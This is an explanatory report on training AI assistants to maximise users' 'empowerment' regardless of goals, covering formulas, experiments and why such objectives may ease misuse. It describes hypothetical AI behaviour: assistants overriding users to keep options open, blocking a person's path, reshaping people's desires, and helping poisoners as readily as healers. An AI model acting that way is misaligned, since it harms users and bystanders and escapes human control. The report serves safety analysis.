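# AI assistants trained to empower users whatever their goals, and the problem of misuse

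## What does it mean for an assistant to be indifferent to its user's goals?

An AI assistant helps a person, its *user*, with tasks ranging from finishing a line of code to steering a robot arm. Most assistants need some idea of what the user wants to be of much use. Some researchers try to avoid this requirement by training the assistant to increase what the user is able to do, leaving the user to choose what to do with that ability. Such a training objective is *goal-indifferent* (many papers say "goal-agnostic") because it rewards growth in the user's abilities regardless of the user's goal. An assistant trained this way would also increase the abilities of users who want to hurt people.

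An option-widening assistant changes the user's surroundings so that the user can get more of the things they might want, without estimating which ones they want. Two more familiar designs are the task-following assistant, which carries out a stated instruction such as "sort this list", and the goal-inferring assistant, which estimates what the user wants from what they do or say and then helps with that. Researchers often model the second design as an assistance game, in which the person and the machine work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is.

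*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C. A goal-inferring robot watches the person, wrongly concludes that they are heading for B, and opens B instead. An option-widening robot, without guessing the goal, opens both B and C because each leads somewhere the person could not otherwise go. It leaves A shut because the person cannot fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. A task-following robot would have done just as well if the person had named the door. The other two designs are for cases where people do not or cannot say what they want.

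### Counting what a person can do

The option-widening robot increases *empowerment*, a measure, in bits, of how much a person's actions can influence what happens later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it as a measure of preparedness, using the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in the house, because owning it leaves them prepared to open one later.

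When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes a person can bring about. Someone who can bring about 8 different outcomes has 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit. If only the rooms matter in the door example, opening B alone gives the person one destination and 0 bits. Opening B and C gives two destinations and 1 bit, and opening A and D as well still gives 1 bit. When results depend partly on chance, the calculation needs a fuller formula, in which options that a person cannot rely on add less empowerment.

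Empowerment depends on the number of outcomes, not on what they are. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe goals as "completely absent" from it. A newer measure, from Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), includes goals but treats them all alike. It is based on how likely a person would be to attain each goal on a wide list of those they might have. Someone who is sure to attain whichever of *k* goals they choose has log2 *k* bits, by the same counting rule as before. One of the paper's axioms, neutrality, comes close to a formal definition of indifference: a person's score may depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. If the person's chances of planting a garden and burgling a house were swapped,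 so that the garden became harder and the burglary easier, the score would stay the same.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, observe that a robot maximising its own empowerment might prefer a spot from which it could jump off a cliff. It would not jump, because the fall would leave it with fewer options. When an assistant maximises a user's empowerment, similar foresight can protect the user from a fall, but it does nothing for a *bystander* (anyone other than the user whom the assistant's actions affect), because the assistant does not count bystanders' options. Heitzig and Potham do count everyone's options, and this report later considers whether that is enough.

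An assistant can also be indifferent to its user's goals without being obedient. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a couple who, if they have a child, can travel to far fewer places on holiday. An assistant that aimed only to maximize the number of open options might get in the way of their having one. The paper lists this among the risks of its own method.

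### Why anyone would want it

The case for indifference begins with how often assistants can be wrong about what people want. Myers and colleagues point out that people act in ways that do not serve their goals, sometimes do not know their goals, and change their minds. Du and colleagues add two technical sources of error: the assistant may have a poor model of how people behave, or the list of goals it chooses from may leave out the right one. Heitzig and Potham cite a deeper objection, that human goals are non-identifiable. Several different goals can fit the same behaviour, and no amount of observation can show which one the person has.

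Guessing a user's goal wrongly can also be worse than not helping. In one of Du and colleagues' simulations, an assistant that misjudged the goal sometimes put an obstacle on the spot the person was trying to reach.

Autonomy also matters, even when the assistant guesses the user's goal correctly. Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path and let the person walk. Both reach the goal, but only clearing a path leaves the person in charge. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes the same issue in software, where programmers accept a long block of suggested code and then spend their time fixing its one wrong assumption. It proposes an assistant that writes the predictable part and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make.

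Privacy is another, less developed reason. Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about what any particular person wants, and they expect training it to require mostly statistics about people's goals in general. They offer this as protection against mistaken models of individuals, but it would also give developers less reason to collect evidence about what each user is trying to do.

One of the original reasons for using empowerment has weakened. Salge and Polani turned to it partly because the robots of the time could not interpret a rule such as "do no harm", and they wanted something that worked without language. They did not offer it as a complete account of ethical behaviour. Language models can now recognise many harmful requests, so a designer who leaves harm out of the objective today is making a choice that designers in 2017 largely did not have. The risk of guessing a user's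 goals wrongly is also a limited argument for empowerment, because Du and colleagues found that inferring goals worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct.

### Misuse, and what it is not

*Misuse* is a user's deliberate use of an assistant to harm others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the user as supplying the harmful objective. The system may follow its instructions correctly throughout, so misuse, unlike several other ways in which assistants do damage, does not require a malfunction.

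An accident is a result nobody wanted, such as a coding assistant deleting the wrong files because it misread a request. Better goal inference prevents many accidents of this kind, but on its own it does nothing against misuse, because an assistant that understood a burglar's goals perfectly and had no further instructions would help with the burglary more effectively.

An assistant can also harm bystanders without anyone intending it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. The manager means no harm, and the assistant may not represent the others' needs at all.

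An AI system that seeks power for itself is a different problem. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train an assistant to increase its own empowerment, which would produce a general power-seeking agent, but they distinguish this from their own work, where the objective is to empower the human. Myers and colleagues raise an intermediate case, in which whoever trains the system could flip the sign of the objective so that the system reduces the options of a chosen person, such as a political opponent. The developer or operator is responsible in that case, whereas the concern here is mostly with users.

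Two more terms come from older fields with similar problems. Knowledge, goods or capabilities are *dual use* if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a program that finds security flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. *Screening* means deciding, before or during help, whether to refuse, limit or review a request or a person. Empowerment is nearly dual use by definition, since a wider range of reachable outcomes will usually include some bad ones. On misuse, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* focuses on how much assistance changes what a particular user can accomplish, which is very nearly the quantity that an option-widening assistant learns to increase.

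The central worry is that a system trained to help without considering what its help is for has no reason to notice a harmful purpose. In the doors example, suppose the person wants C because someone else's medicine is behind it. The robot's score for opening C would not change. Its score would fall if it kept the door shut, so the training penalizes refusal.

So far, no experiment has tested this argument. Volunteers used Du and colleagues' assistant to land a simulated spacecraft and Ellis and colleagues' assistant to solve programming problems. Neither study included a user who was trying to hurt someone.

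### Objective, model and product

How much the worry matters depends on which part of the system is indifferent. A fact about a training formula does not establish what a company's service will do for a criminal, because there are two gaps in that inference.

| Level | What indifference would mean there | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The reward is the same whichever goal the user has | Read the formula |
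| Trained model | The model gives the same help whether the evident purpose is harmless or harmful | Test the model on matched requests |
| Deployed product | No policy, account check or monitor takes purpose into account | Examine the operator's rules, filters and logs |

First, a model can differ from the objective it was trained on. Ellis and colleagues started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, then trained them further with their own method. Any tendency those models had to refuse requests may have survived or faded during the extra training. The study measured how often programs worked and which assistant people preferred, so it does not show which happened. A model can also learn to track users' goals even when its objective is indifferent to them. Knowing what a program is for helps predict what the programmer will type next, so a network may learn to represent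 that purpose even though the reward has no term for it.

A model's behaviour can also fail to take account of harm even when its training objective does. Developers may train a model to refuse harmful requests and still end up with one that helps when a user rewords the request or leaves out its purpose.

A product can take account of users' goals even if the model inside it is indifferent to them. A company can place the model behind a separate filter, require users to prove who they are, or keep logs for staff to review. In research on empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to monitor how much power the users of a deployed system retain, which requires a record of the goal each user was pursuing. They advise against training on this measurement, because a system rewarded on its own measurement corrupts it. The monitor is meant to detect people losing power, not to catch wrongdoers,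 but it shows that a developer can keep goals out of the reward and still examine them elsewhere. The developer loses this option with an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, because the download includes what the model has learned but not the developer's filters and account checks.

No commercial assistant today is trained only to empower its users. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the usual aims of alignment training as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and notes that assistants will often refuse users with malicious intent. Ellis and colleagues believed they were the first to use empowerment to train language-model agents, and they worked with small models on competitive programming problems.

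Commercial systems raise a similar problem, even if their developers never adopted a theory of empowerment. A general-purpose *agent*, an assistant that carries out many steps by itself, can write and run code, search for information and operate other software, which widens what almost any user can do. How much it adds depends on the user's expertise, the task, the model's reliability, and the tools and restrictions that come with it. Requests often don't include the user's purpose. An administrator and an intruder could use the same words to ask for a list of every machine on a network that still has its factory password.

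## How do such objectives work, and do they help people?

Counting outcomes and taking a logarithm gives a person's empowerment only when every action has one certain result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, supplied the general definition. They were looking for one quantity that could guide any animal or robot in any surroundings. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. To measure what these have in common, they borrowed from the theory of communication and treated the world as a noisy telephone line. Actions go in at one end, and what the person or animal perceives some time later comes out at the other. Empowerment is the line's *channel capacity*, the largest amount of information it can carry:

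*E* = max over *p*(*a*ₜⁿ) of *I*(*A*ₜⁿ; *S*ₜ₊ₙ)

For a person, *A*ₜⁿ is a sequence of *n* actions starting at time *t*, and *S*ₜ₊ₙ is what the person perceives *n* steps later. The term *p*(*a*ₜⁿ) is the probability of choosing each possible sequence. *I* is *mutual information*, the average number of bits the later perception gives about which sequence the person chose. "Max" means that the calculation uses the *p*(*a*ₜⁿ) that makes this number largest. The term *p*(*s*ₜ₊ₙ | *a*ₜⁿ) is the probability of each perception after each sequence of actions. It represents how the world responds to those actions, and the maximisation leaves it fixed.

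Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose a wheelchair user can push a joystick left or right. If the chair always follows the joystick, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where it will go and none once the push is known, so empowerment is 1 bit. If the chair goes the wrong way one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the push, and empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If it goes the wrong way half the time, empowerment is zero, even though the chair can still end up in either place. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world", and the faulty joystick makes the user's influence less reliable.

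Most later work replaces perceptions with the state of the world. Work on assistance makes a bigger change by having the assistant maximise somebody else's empowerment instead of its own. Empowerment is still hard to calculate. A person with five possible moves at each step has almost 10 million sequences of ten moves, and the formula requires finding the best way of choosing among all of them. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid this calculation.

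### Adding a person's options to the reward

AvE, the 2020 method behind the four-door example, trains an assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Du and colleagues add one term to the reward:

*R*(*s*ₐ, *s*ₕ) = *R*ₒᵣᵢ₉ᵢₙₐₗ(*s*ₐ, *s*ₕ) + *c* × *E*(*s*ₕ)

Here *s*ₐ is the assistant's state and *s*ₕ the human's. The original reward covers anything else the designers care about, such as avoiding collisions. *E*(*s*ₕ) is the assistant's estimate of the human's empowerment, and *c* ≥ 0 sets the weight of that estimate.

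In a small grid, the estimate is easy to compute by simulating 1,000 random futures, counting the different states in which they end, and taking the logarithm. Counting doesn't work when positions vary continuously, because almost every future then ends in a slightly different state. Du and colleagues instead simulate a handful of random futures and use the variance of the final states to measure their spread. If ten random flights from the same point finish far apart, that point gets a high score. This shortcut assumes that chance plays a small and similar part everywhere, because variance doesn't distinguish spread caused by control from spread caused by noise.

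Their first test used a simulated person who walked straight towards a goal but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know the goal. In one version, four blocks shut the person in at the centre of the grid, and in the other, two blocks trapped the person in a corner. Each entry below gives the success rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

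| Assistant | Trapped at the centre | Trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, one of them right | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, both wrong | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Empowerment, by counting states | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Empowerment, by the spread shortcut | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |
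| Assistant that knew the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant blocked the true goal by mistake and could not recover. The person walked up to the block and waited, and because a waiting person gives no new evidence, the assistant never corrected its guess. The empowerment assistant had no guess to get wrong, but it was slower. At the centre it took 4.8 steps against 2.57 for goal inference with a short, correct list. (The 2.27 steps for the long list look better than they should, because that average leaves out the half of the trials that failed.)

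In the second test, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A computer copilot shared the controls and could override the player. It received data on the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. After 25 practice rounds, each participant played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the empowerment term and 50 with a copilot trained without it. The order varied, and participants did not know how the two copilots differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. The empowerment copilot tended to slow and steady the craft, leaving the player to steer it to the landing site.

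This is good evidence that the extra term helped, but the copilot was not fully indifferent to the player's goal. Its original reward depended on landing at the right site, so training rewarded it for the player's success even though it could not see the flags. The experiment therefore measures what an empowerment bonus adds to a goal-based reward. The benefit also depended on the kind of mistakes the player made. Du and colleagues first tried the copilots with simulated pilots. One pilot, which chose a wrong action 30% of the time, landed 8.5% of its flights with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. Another, which kept repeating its last action, did about equally well with both.

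The survey results give weaker support to the idea that empowerment protects autonomy. Participants agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale), and that difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. They also rated it higher for leaving them in sufficient control (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after the correction.

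Du and colleagues tried values of the weight *c* from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the player could not land. The researchers attributed this to too much emphasis on stability. The formula gives another reason to expect hovering, because a craft on the ground has fewer places to go than one in the air.

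### Counting states without a simulator

AvE needs a simulator of the world to run its random futures. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. Their helper assists another program, which they call the leader, and they tried three measures of how much choice the leader has. The simplest is the number of states the leader can reach within *n* steps. The second is the entropy of those states, or how uncertain the leader's state is after *n* steps given its usual behaviour. The third, which takes the least computation, is how varied the leader's next move is.

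These measures are closely related to empowerment. The entropy measure equals empowerment if empowerment is calculated from the leader's actual habits, rather than the best possible way of choosing, and every action has one certain result. When results depend on chance, the two differ because the entropy measure doesn't subtract for noise, so the joystick that works half the time would score a full bit on it.

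In one test, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper held the door open if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In another, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor that the leader could enter without help. A helper with a short look-ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few moves available in the corridor and the helper's score would fall. With a longer look-ahead, the helper no longer did this. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE on the same two tests with look-aheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only at 3 steps, but at that setting it also blocked the corridor, so no setting passed both tests.

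The approach did well in larger games. When two programs had to cooperate to gather apples, a helper rewarded only for how much choice the leader had did nearly as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three choice-maximising helpers kept pursuers away from the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when it is caught. The leader in all of these games was a trained program, so the results show that the method can work, but not how people would respond to it.

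### Learning from how the person behaves

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* drops the search for the best possible way of acting. Its objective is *effective empowerment*, which measures influence under the way the person actually behaves:

*E*(π_H, π_R) = the expected sum over *t* of γᵗ × *I*(*a*ₜᴴ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ)

The symbols π_H and π_R stand for the policies of the human and the assistant (R for robot), the rules each uses to pick actions. The state at time *t* is *s*ₜ, the human's action at that time is *a*ₜᴴ, and *s*⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, usually soon but occasionally much later. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead that later time tends to be (about ten steps on average when γ is 0.9) and makes influence in the near future count for more than influence in the distant future. The sum matters because an assistant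 that considered only present influence would never act now to give the person more influence later.

Unlike channel capacity, effective empowerment depends on how the person actually uses the joystick. If the chair always obeys, someone who pushes left and right equally often has 1 bit of effective empowerment, someone who pushes left nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and someone who always pushes left has none. The channel capacity is 1 bit in all three cases. An assistant with this objective therefore gets no reward for adding an option that the person's habits would never lead them to use. The formula contains no goal, but habits reflect goals, so in practice effective empowerment depends somewhat more on what the person wants than the original measure does.

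The method estimates this quantity by *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to match each moment with the future that really followed it, out of a batch of futures that followed other moments. Training repeats four steps:

1. The assistant and the human act together, and the system records what happened.
2. One network learns to match futures to moments from the situation and both parties' actions. Another does the same without the human's action. A third encodes the futures themselves.
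3. For each recorded future, the system subtracts the second network's matching score from the first's. The difference estimates the logarithm of a ratio: how likely that future was given the human's action, divided by how likely it was without knowing the action.
4. The assistant receives this difference as its reward and adjusts its behaviour by reinforcement learning.

If soup becomes twice as likely after the cook picks up an onion, the ratio is 2 and the reward is 1 bit. The assistant never needs information about whether the cook wants soup.

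Myers and colleagues first reran the block-moving task. With two blocks, their method reached about the same reward as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which scored below an assistant that moved at random. They then tested their method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the human's role.

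| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, beating the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Reward inference did no better than random behaviour in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so beating it here is only weak evidence that the new method would beat goal inference done well. In one recorded game, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. The objective favours this behaviour because following the human's lead gives the human's action more effect, whether or not it is the quickest way to a meal.

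The paper also proves, under strong assumptions, a link between effective empowerment and the average reward people obtain. It lists several practical limits. The assistant has to observe the human's actions, which can be hard outside a game, and learn by trial and error alongside the human. The tests also involved no real people.

### Writing the predictable part and then stopping

Ellis and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the one behind the 2024 method, brought the idea to language models in 2025 with a method called Empower. Trial and error with real programmers would be slow and expensive, so Empower learns from finished programs. It takes a program, cuts it at a random point, and asks how much of what comes next was predictable. The assistant then learns to write that much and stop:

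*i** = the largest *i* for which −log₂ π̂(ℓₙ₊₁…ℓₙ₊ᵢ | ℓ₁…ℓₙ) < η

ℓ₁…ℓₙ is the text before the cut, split into tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes. ℓₙ₊₁…ℓₙ₊ᵢ are the next *i* tokens the author wrote. π̂ is the probability that a language model gives to those tokens, and η is a threshold that the designer picks. The method keeps extending the continuation as long as its total probability stays above 2 to the power −η. With η at 0.32, the value in the simulated tests, the probability must stay above 80%.

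Suppose a program reads a list of scores and then finds the highest one. The program is cut off partway through its first line, after `scores = [int(x) for x in input(`. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| What the author wrote next | Its probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| `)` | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| `.split()` | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| `]` and a new line | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| `best` | 0.30 | 0.27 |
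| `= max(scores)` | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Almost any programmer would finish the first line this way. The programmer then has to decide what to do with the scores, and might sort them or add them up. The running total falls below 0.80 at `best`, so the assistant learns to complete the line and leave the next one to the programmer. The model that estimates the probabilities is given only the code so far, not the description of the problem it is meant to solve.

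This rule is only loosely linked to empowerment. Ellis and colleagues start from effective empowerment but keep only one step of it, the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the text that eventually follows. They then use the fact that this information cannot exceed the entropy of the next token. If everyone would type the same thing, typing it gives the programmer no influence over the rest of the program. They estimate the entropy from one example, using a language model's probabilities in place of the programmer's, and call the result a rough approximation.

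Low entropy implies low empowerment, which justifies handing predictable text to the assistant, but high entropy does not imply high empowerment. For example, a programmer's choice between `best` and `top` as a variable name is hard to predict and changes almost nothing. Empower also has no reward that measures what happens to the user. It selects examples for an assistant to imitate, and a sceptic could fairly describe the product as an autocomplete that stops when it is unsure. Ellis and colleagues come close to saying this in their plain-language summary for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference where they presented the work in 2026. They describe training on text that the assistant is confident every human would write.

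For the simulated tests, Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on 4,138 competition problems, each with one solution attempted by another language model. They did not filter out wrong solutions. A language model then played the programmer on 554 new problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion before adding up to 10 tokens of its own. The table compares the share of problems solved with Empower and with whichever alternative did best. The alternatives included the untrained assistant, the same assistant limited to 10 tokens, and assistants trained to continue for a fixed or random length.

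| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, though its lead in the first row is about the size of the standard error. The 2025 paper's headline figure, a 192% average increase in the success rate, is more flattering. The closest match in its tables is the second row, where Llama-3.1-8B solved 28.2% of problems with Empower and 9.7% after training to continue for 20 tokens. But the same model solved 17.0% with no extra training, so a fairer figure for that row is a gain of about two-thirds. None of the alternatives was a programmer working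 alone, so the results don't show how much any of these assistants helped. The ICML abstract still reports the results from real users but no longer includes the 192% figure.

The study with real users had 18 participants. Each got one of two short Python problems, such as simulating a walk across a grid with squares of lava. They worked on it for 25 minutes without help, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

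Fourteen of the 18 participants, or 78%, said they would rather use the Empower assistant. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but chance could easily produce that margin. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, hence the reported 31% higher acceptance rate. They also deleted less of what they had accepted, 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion against 12.9. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. Although most participants preferred Empower, they accepted slightly fewer suggestions from it in total, roughly 17 per person on average against 21. The study did not report whether either assistant helped them finish more often or sooner, and they had already spent 25 minutes on the same problem before using the assistants.

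Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 for this study because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. That lowers the probability threshold from 80% to about 6%. In the example above, an assistant trained at this setting would learn to write `best = max(scores)` and continue. The preferred version was more restrained than an untrained model, but it made many more of the programmer's choices than one would expect from the theory of leaving decisions to the human.

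Du and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues tested their assistants with 38 real users in total, each of whom spent an afternoon or less on a game or a short exercise. Ellis and colleagues expect Empower to work for writing, for navigating software, and for agents that take a step whenever they can predict that the user would take it. The closest evidence they cite is a 2025 study that measured empowerment, in which Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner found that language-model agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to do better on web tasks. Yang and colleagues treat a fall in a bystander's empowerment as a sign that an assistant has reduced that person's agency.

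### Do people want anything besides options?

Some writers on AI alignment argue that empowerment is almost the only thing a safe and very capable AI would need to pursue on people's behalf, a much larger claim than any of these experiments could support. They start from the idea that very different long-term goals call for the same means. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to sail round the world both do better with health, money, knowledge and time. Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on a mathematical version of this idea from Turner and colleagues (2019), who showed that in worlds with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions favour the action that keeps more future states within reach. AI safety researchers usually read such results as a warning that a capable AI would seek power for itself. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead conclude that if options serve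 most goals, giving someone options is a good way to help when their goal is unknown.

If the same reasoning holds over very long periods, an AI could serve people's future values by empowering them, without knowing those values in detail. What is best for people's power to act today would also be best for whatever they value in the distant future. An AI that tried to learn human values in detail would probably get some of them wrong, and the values may change anyway. An empowering AI would first build up resources and abilities for people, who would then use them as they liked. Advocates accept that this works only for the long term, and they would add a model learned from human behaviour to account for people's immediate wishes.

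Critics reply that people want friendship, beauty, fun and love for their own sake, and value options mostly for what they can get with them. Getting those things uses up options, since money spent on a holiday can't be spent on something else. An AI that always preferred people to have more options later would have a reason to discourage them from using any. If it could influence what people want, it would also have a reason to make them want such things less. For example, automatic contracts might coordinate people more efficiently than trust between friends does, and losing the feeling of trust would then not reduce their measured empowerment.

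The advocates' best answer is to have the AI maximise how empowered people will be at a fixed date, such as 2048. Its objective then doesn't depend on what people do with their power afterwards. At least one critic accepts that this version avoids the problem of hoarding. But before 2048, the AI could still reshape people to be better at accumulating power. To prevent that, advocates rely on the learned model of short-term wishes and a cautious definition of who counts as the same person. The critics then question what the empowerment objective adds. If the learned model is good enough to protect friendship and fun, an AI could aim directly at people's flourishing and increase their options whenever that helped.

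The critics have the stronger argument about ends, since nobody has shown that options are what people ultimately care about. The advocates' argument about options as a means is better, and the experiments support a modest version of it. More options often helped when the assistant had no good way to guess the person's goal. The experiments also showed the hoarding problem on a small scale. The hovering copilot kept the player's options open by preventing the landing, and the helper in the corridor kept the leader's options open by keeping the leader from the apple.

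The researchers fixed one failure by changing the weight on empowerment and the other by changing the look-ahead. They could tell which settings were good because they knew what the player and the leader were trying to do and could count how often each succeeded. The empowerment term did not include these goals, but the researchers used them to choose the settings. An assistant released to the public would serve users whose goals its designers had never tested.

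## Does indifference to goals make misuse harder to screen for?

Some users of such an assistant would intend harm, and its operator would want to detect them. The argument that goal-indifferent training makes this harder starts from a property of mutual information.

### Swapping the cure and the poison

Mutual information depends on how probable each outcome is after each action. Nothing else about the outcomes enters the formula. Imagine a chemist with two procedures. One yields a cure nine times in ten and a poison the tenth time, and the other does the reverse. If the chemist uses them equally often, the choice of procedure carries 0.53 bits about the result, the same as for the joystick that goes wrong one time in ten. Now swap the words "cure" and "poison" everywhere. Every probability keeps its value, so the answer is still 0.53 bits. In general, for any one-to-one renaming *f* of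 the outcomes,

*I*(*A*; *f*(*S*)) = *I*(*A*; *S*)

This holds for every way of choosing actions, so it also holds for the maximum, which is empowerment. An assistant trained only on empowerment gets the same reward for helping the chemist make the poison reliably as for helping with the cure.

Effective empowerment is also indifferent to goals. Suppose the chemist instead has two perfectly reliable procedures, one for the cure and one for the poison. A chemist who makes the cure nine times in ten and the poison once has 0.47 bits of effective empowerment, and so does one who makes the poison nine times in ten and the cure once. Heitzig and Potham deliberately built this indifference into their own measure as the neutrality axiom.

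The approximations are also indifferent to goals, though less strictly. Du and colleagues' shortcut measures how far apart the final positions lie, whatever is at those positions. Ellis and colleagues' rule depends only on how predictable the next stretch of a program is, and a routine line for opening a file may be as predictable in ransomware as in a backup tool. The rule is not completely indifferent, because a language model supplies the probabilities. Ellis and colleagues used the assistant model as it was before they trained it. If its developers had taught it to avoid harmful code, it might give such code a low probability, which would shorten the suggestion. Ellis and colleagues did not test this.

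Designers can still build their values into the score. The equation covers only renamings that keep the outcomes distinct, so if the assistant's description of the world treats a flask of poison and an empty flask as the same outcome, access to the poison adds nothing to the chemist's score. Du and colleagues' reward lets designers do this more openly, because it has a separate term for whatever else they care about, which could include a penalty for poison. Either way, someone has to decide in advance which outcomes are harmful.

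### A theorem about the average user

One result might seem to soften this picture, because it links effective empowerment to what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that

√*E*(π_H, π_R) ≤ (β / e) × *J*(π_H, π_R)

*E* is effective empowerment, and *J* is the average reward people obtain when acting alongside the assistant. The constant e is about 2.718, and β measures how consistently people choose actions that serve their own goals. For a given β, the inequality sets a minimum for *J* that rises with *E*. It holds when the discount γ is close enough to 1, meaning that the assistant looks far ahead.

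*J* is an average over goals. The theorem treats the user's reward function as a random draw, which could represent uncertainty about one person or a population of people with different aims. Each reward function divides a fixed amount of weight among all the states of the world, and the proof assumes that every division is equally likely (apart from a shift and a change of scale, which don't affect how the states rank). It also assumes that people could eventually reach any state.

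Suppose there are 16 states and one of them is a poisoning. Because the assumption treats all states alike, one in 16 of the theorem's imaginary users must value the poisoning above everything else. When such a user succeeds, *J* rises, just as it does when a doctor saves a patient. Myers and colleagues wanted to know whether empowerment helps people get what they want, and under their assumptions it does, on average over good and bad goals alike. They do not present the theorem as a safety guarantee. The proof does not cover a realistic population, in which hardly anyone wants the poisoning. Whatever the population, *J* includes only the users' own rewards, so it leaves out the victims.

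### One key or eight

An assistant trained to empower users whatever their goals can refuse some requests with little loss under its objective. Suppose the objective measures empowerment in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of rooms a person can enter. A person who can enter 8 rooms has 3 bits, and an assistant that opens 8 more raises this to 4. If one of the new rooms holds someone else's medicine, the assistant can keep it closed and still raise the total to about 3.9 bits.

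If each new room has its own key, the assistant can hand over seven keys and keep the eighth. The person then has 15 rooms, or log2 15 = 3.91 bits, which is 0.09 bits less than with all 16. The more rooms there are, the smaller the loss from withholding one, which is about 0.0014 bits with 1,024 rooms. But if a single master key opens all eight new rooms, the assistant can protect the medicine only by withholding that key, and the person loses the whole bit, about eleven times as much as with separate keys.

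A designer could therefore get the assistant to withhold a single key by adding a small penalty for harm, but would need a much larger penalty to get it to withhold the master key. Many of a capable agent's abilities are more like the master key. A developer can stop a model from giving out the recipe for a particular poison without affecting most users, but cannot remove the harmful uses of writing and running code as cleanly, because legitimate and malicious users rely on the same skill.

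Training also makes the assistant favor master keys. For someone who can enter 8 rooms, access to a ninth adds 0.17 bits of empowerment, while the master key, which doubles the number of rooms to 16, adds 1 bit. If the assistant could offer only one of the two, it would learn to offer the master key.

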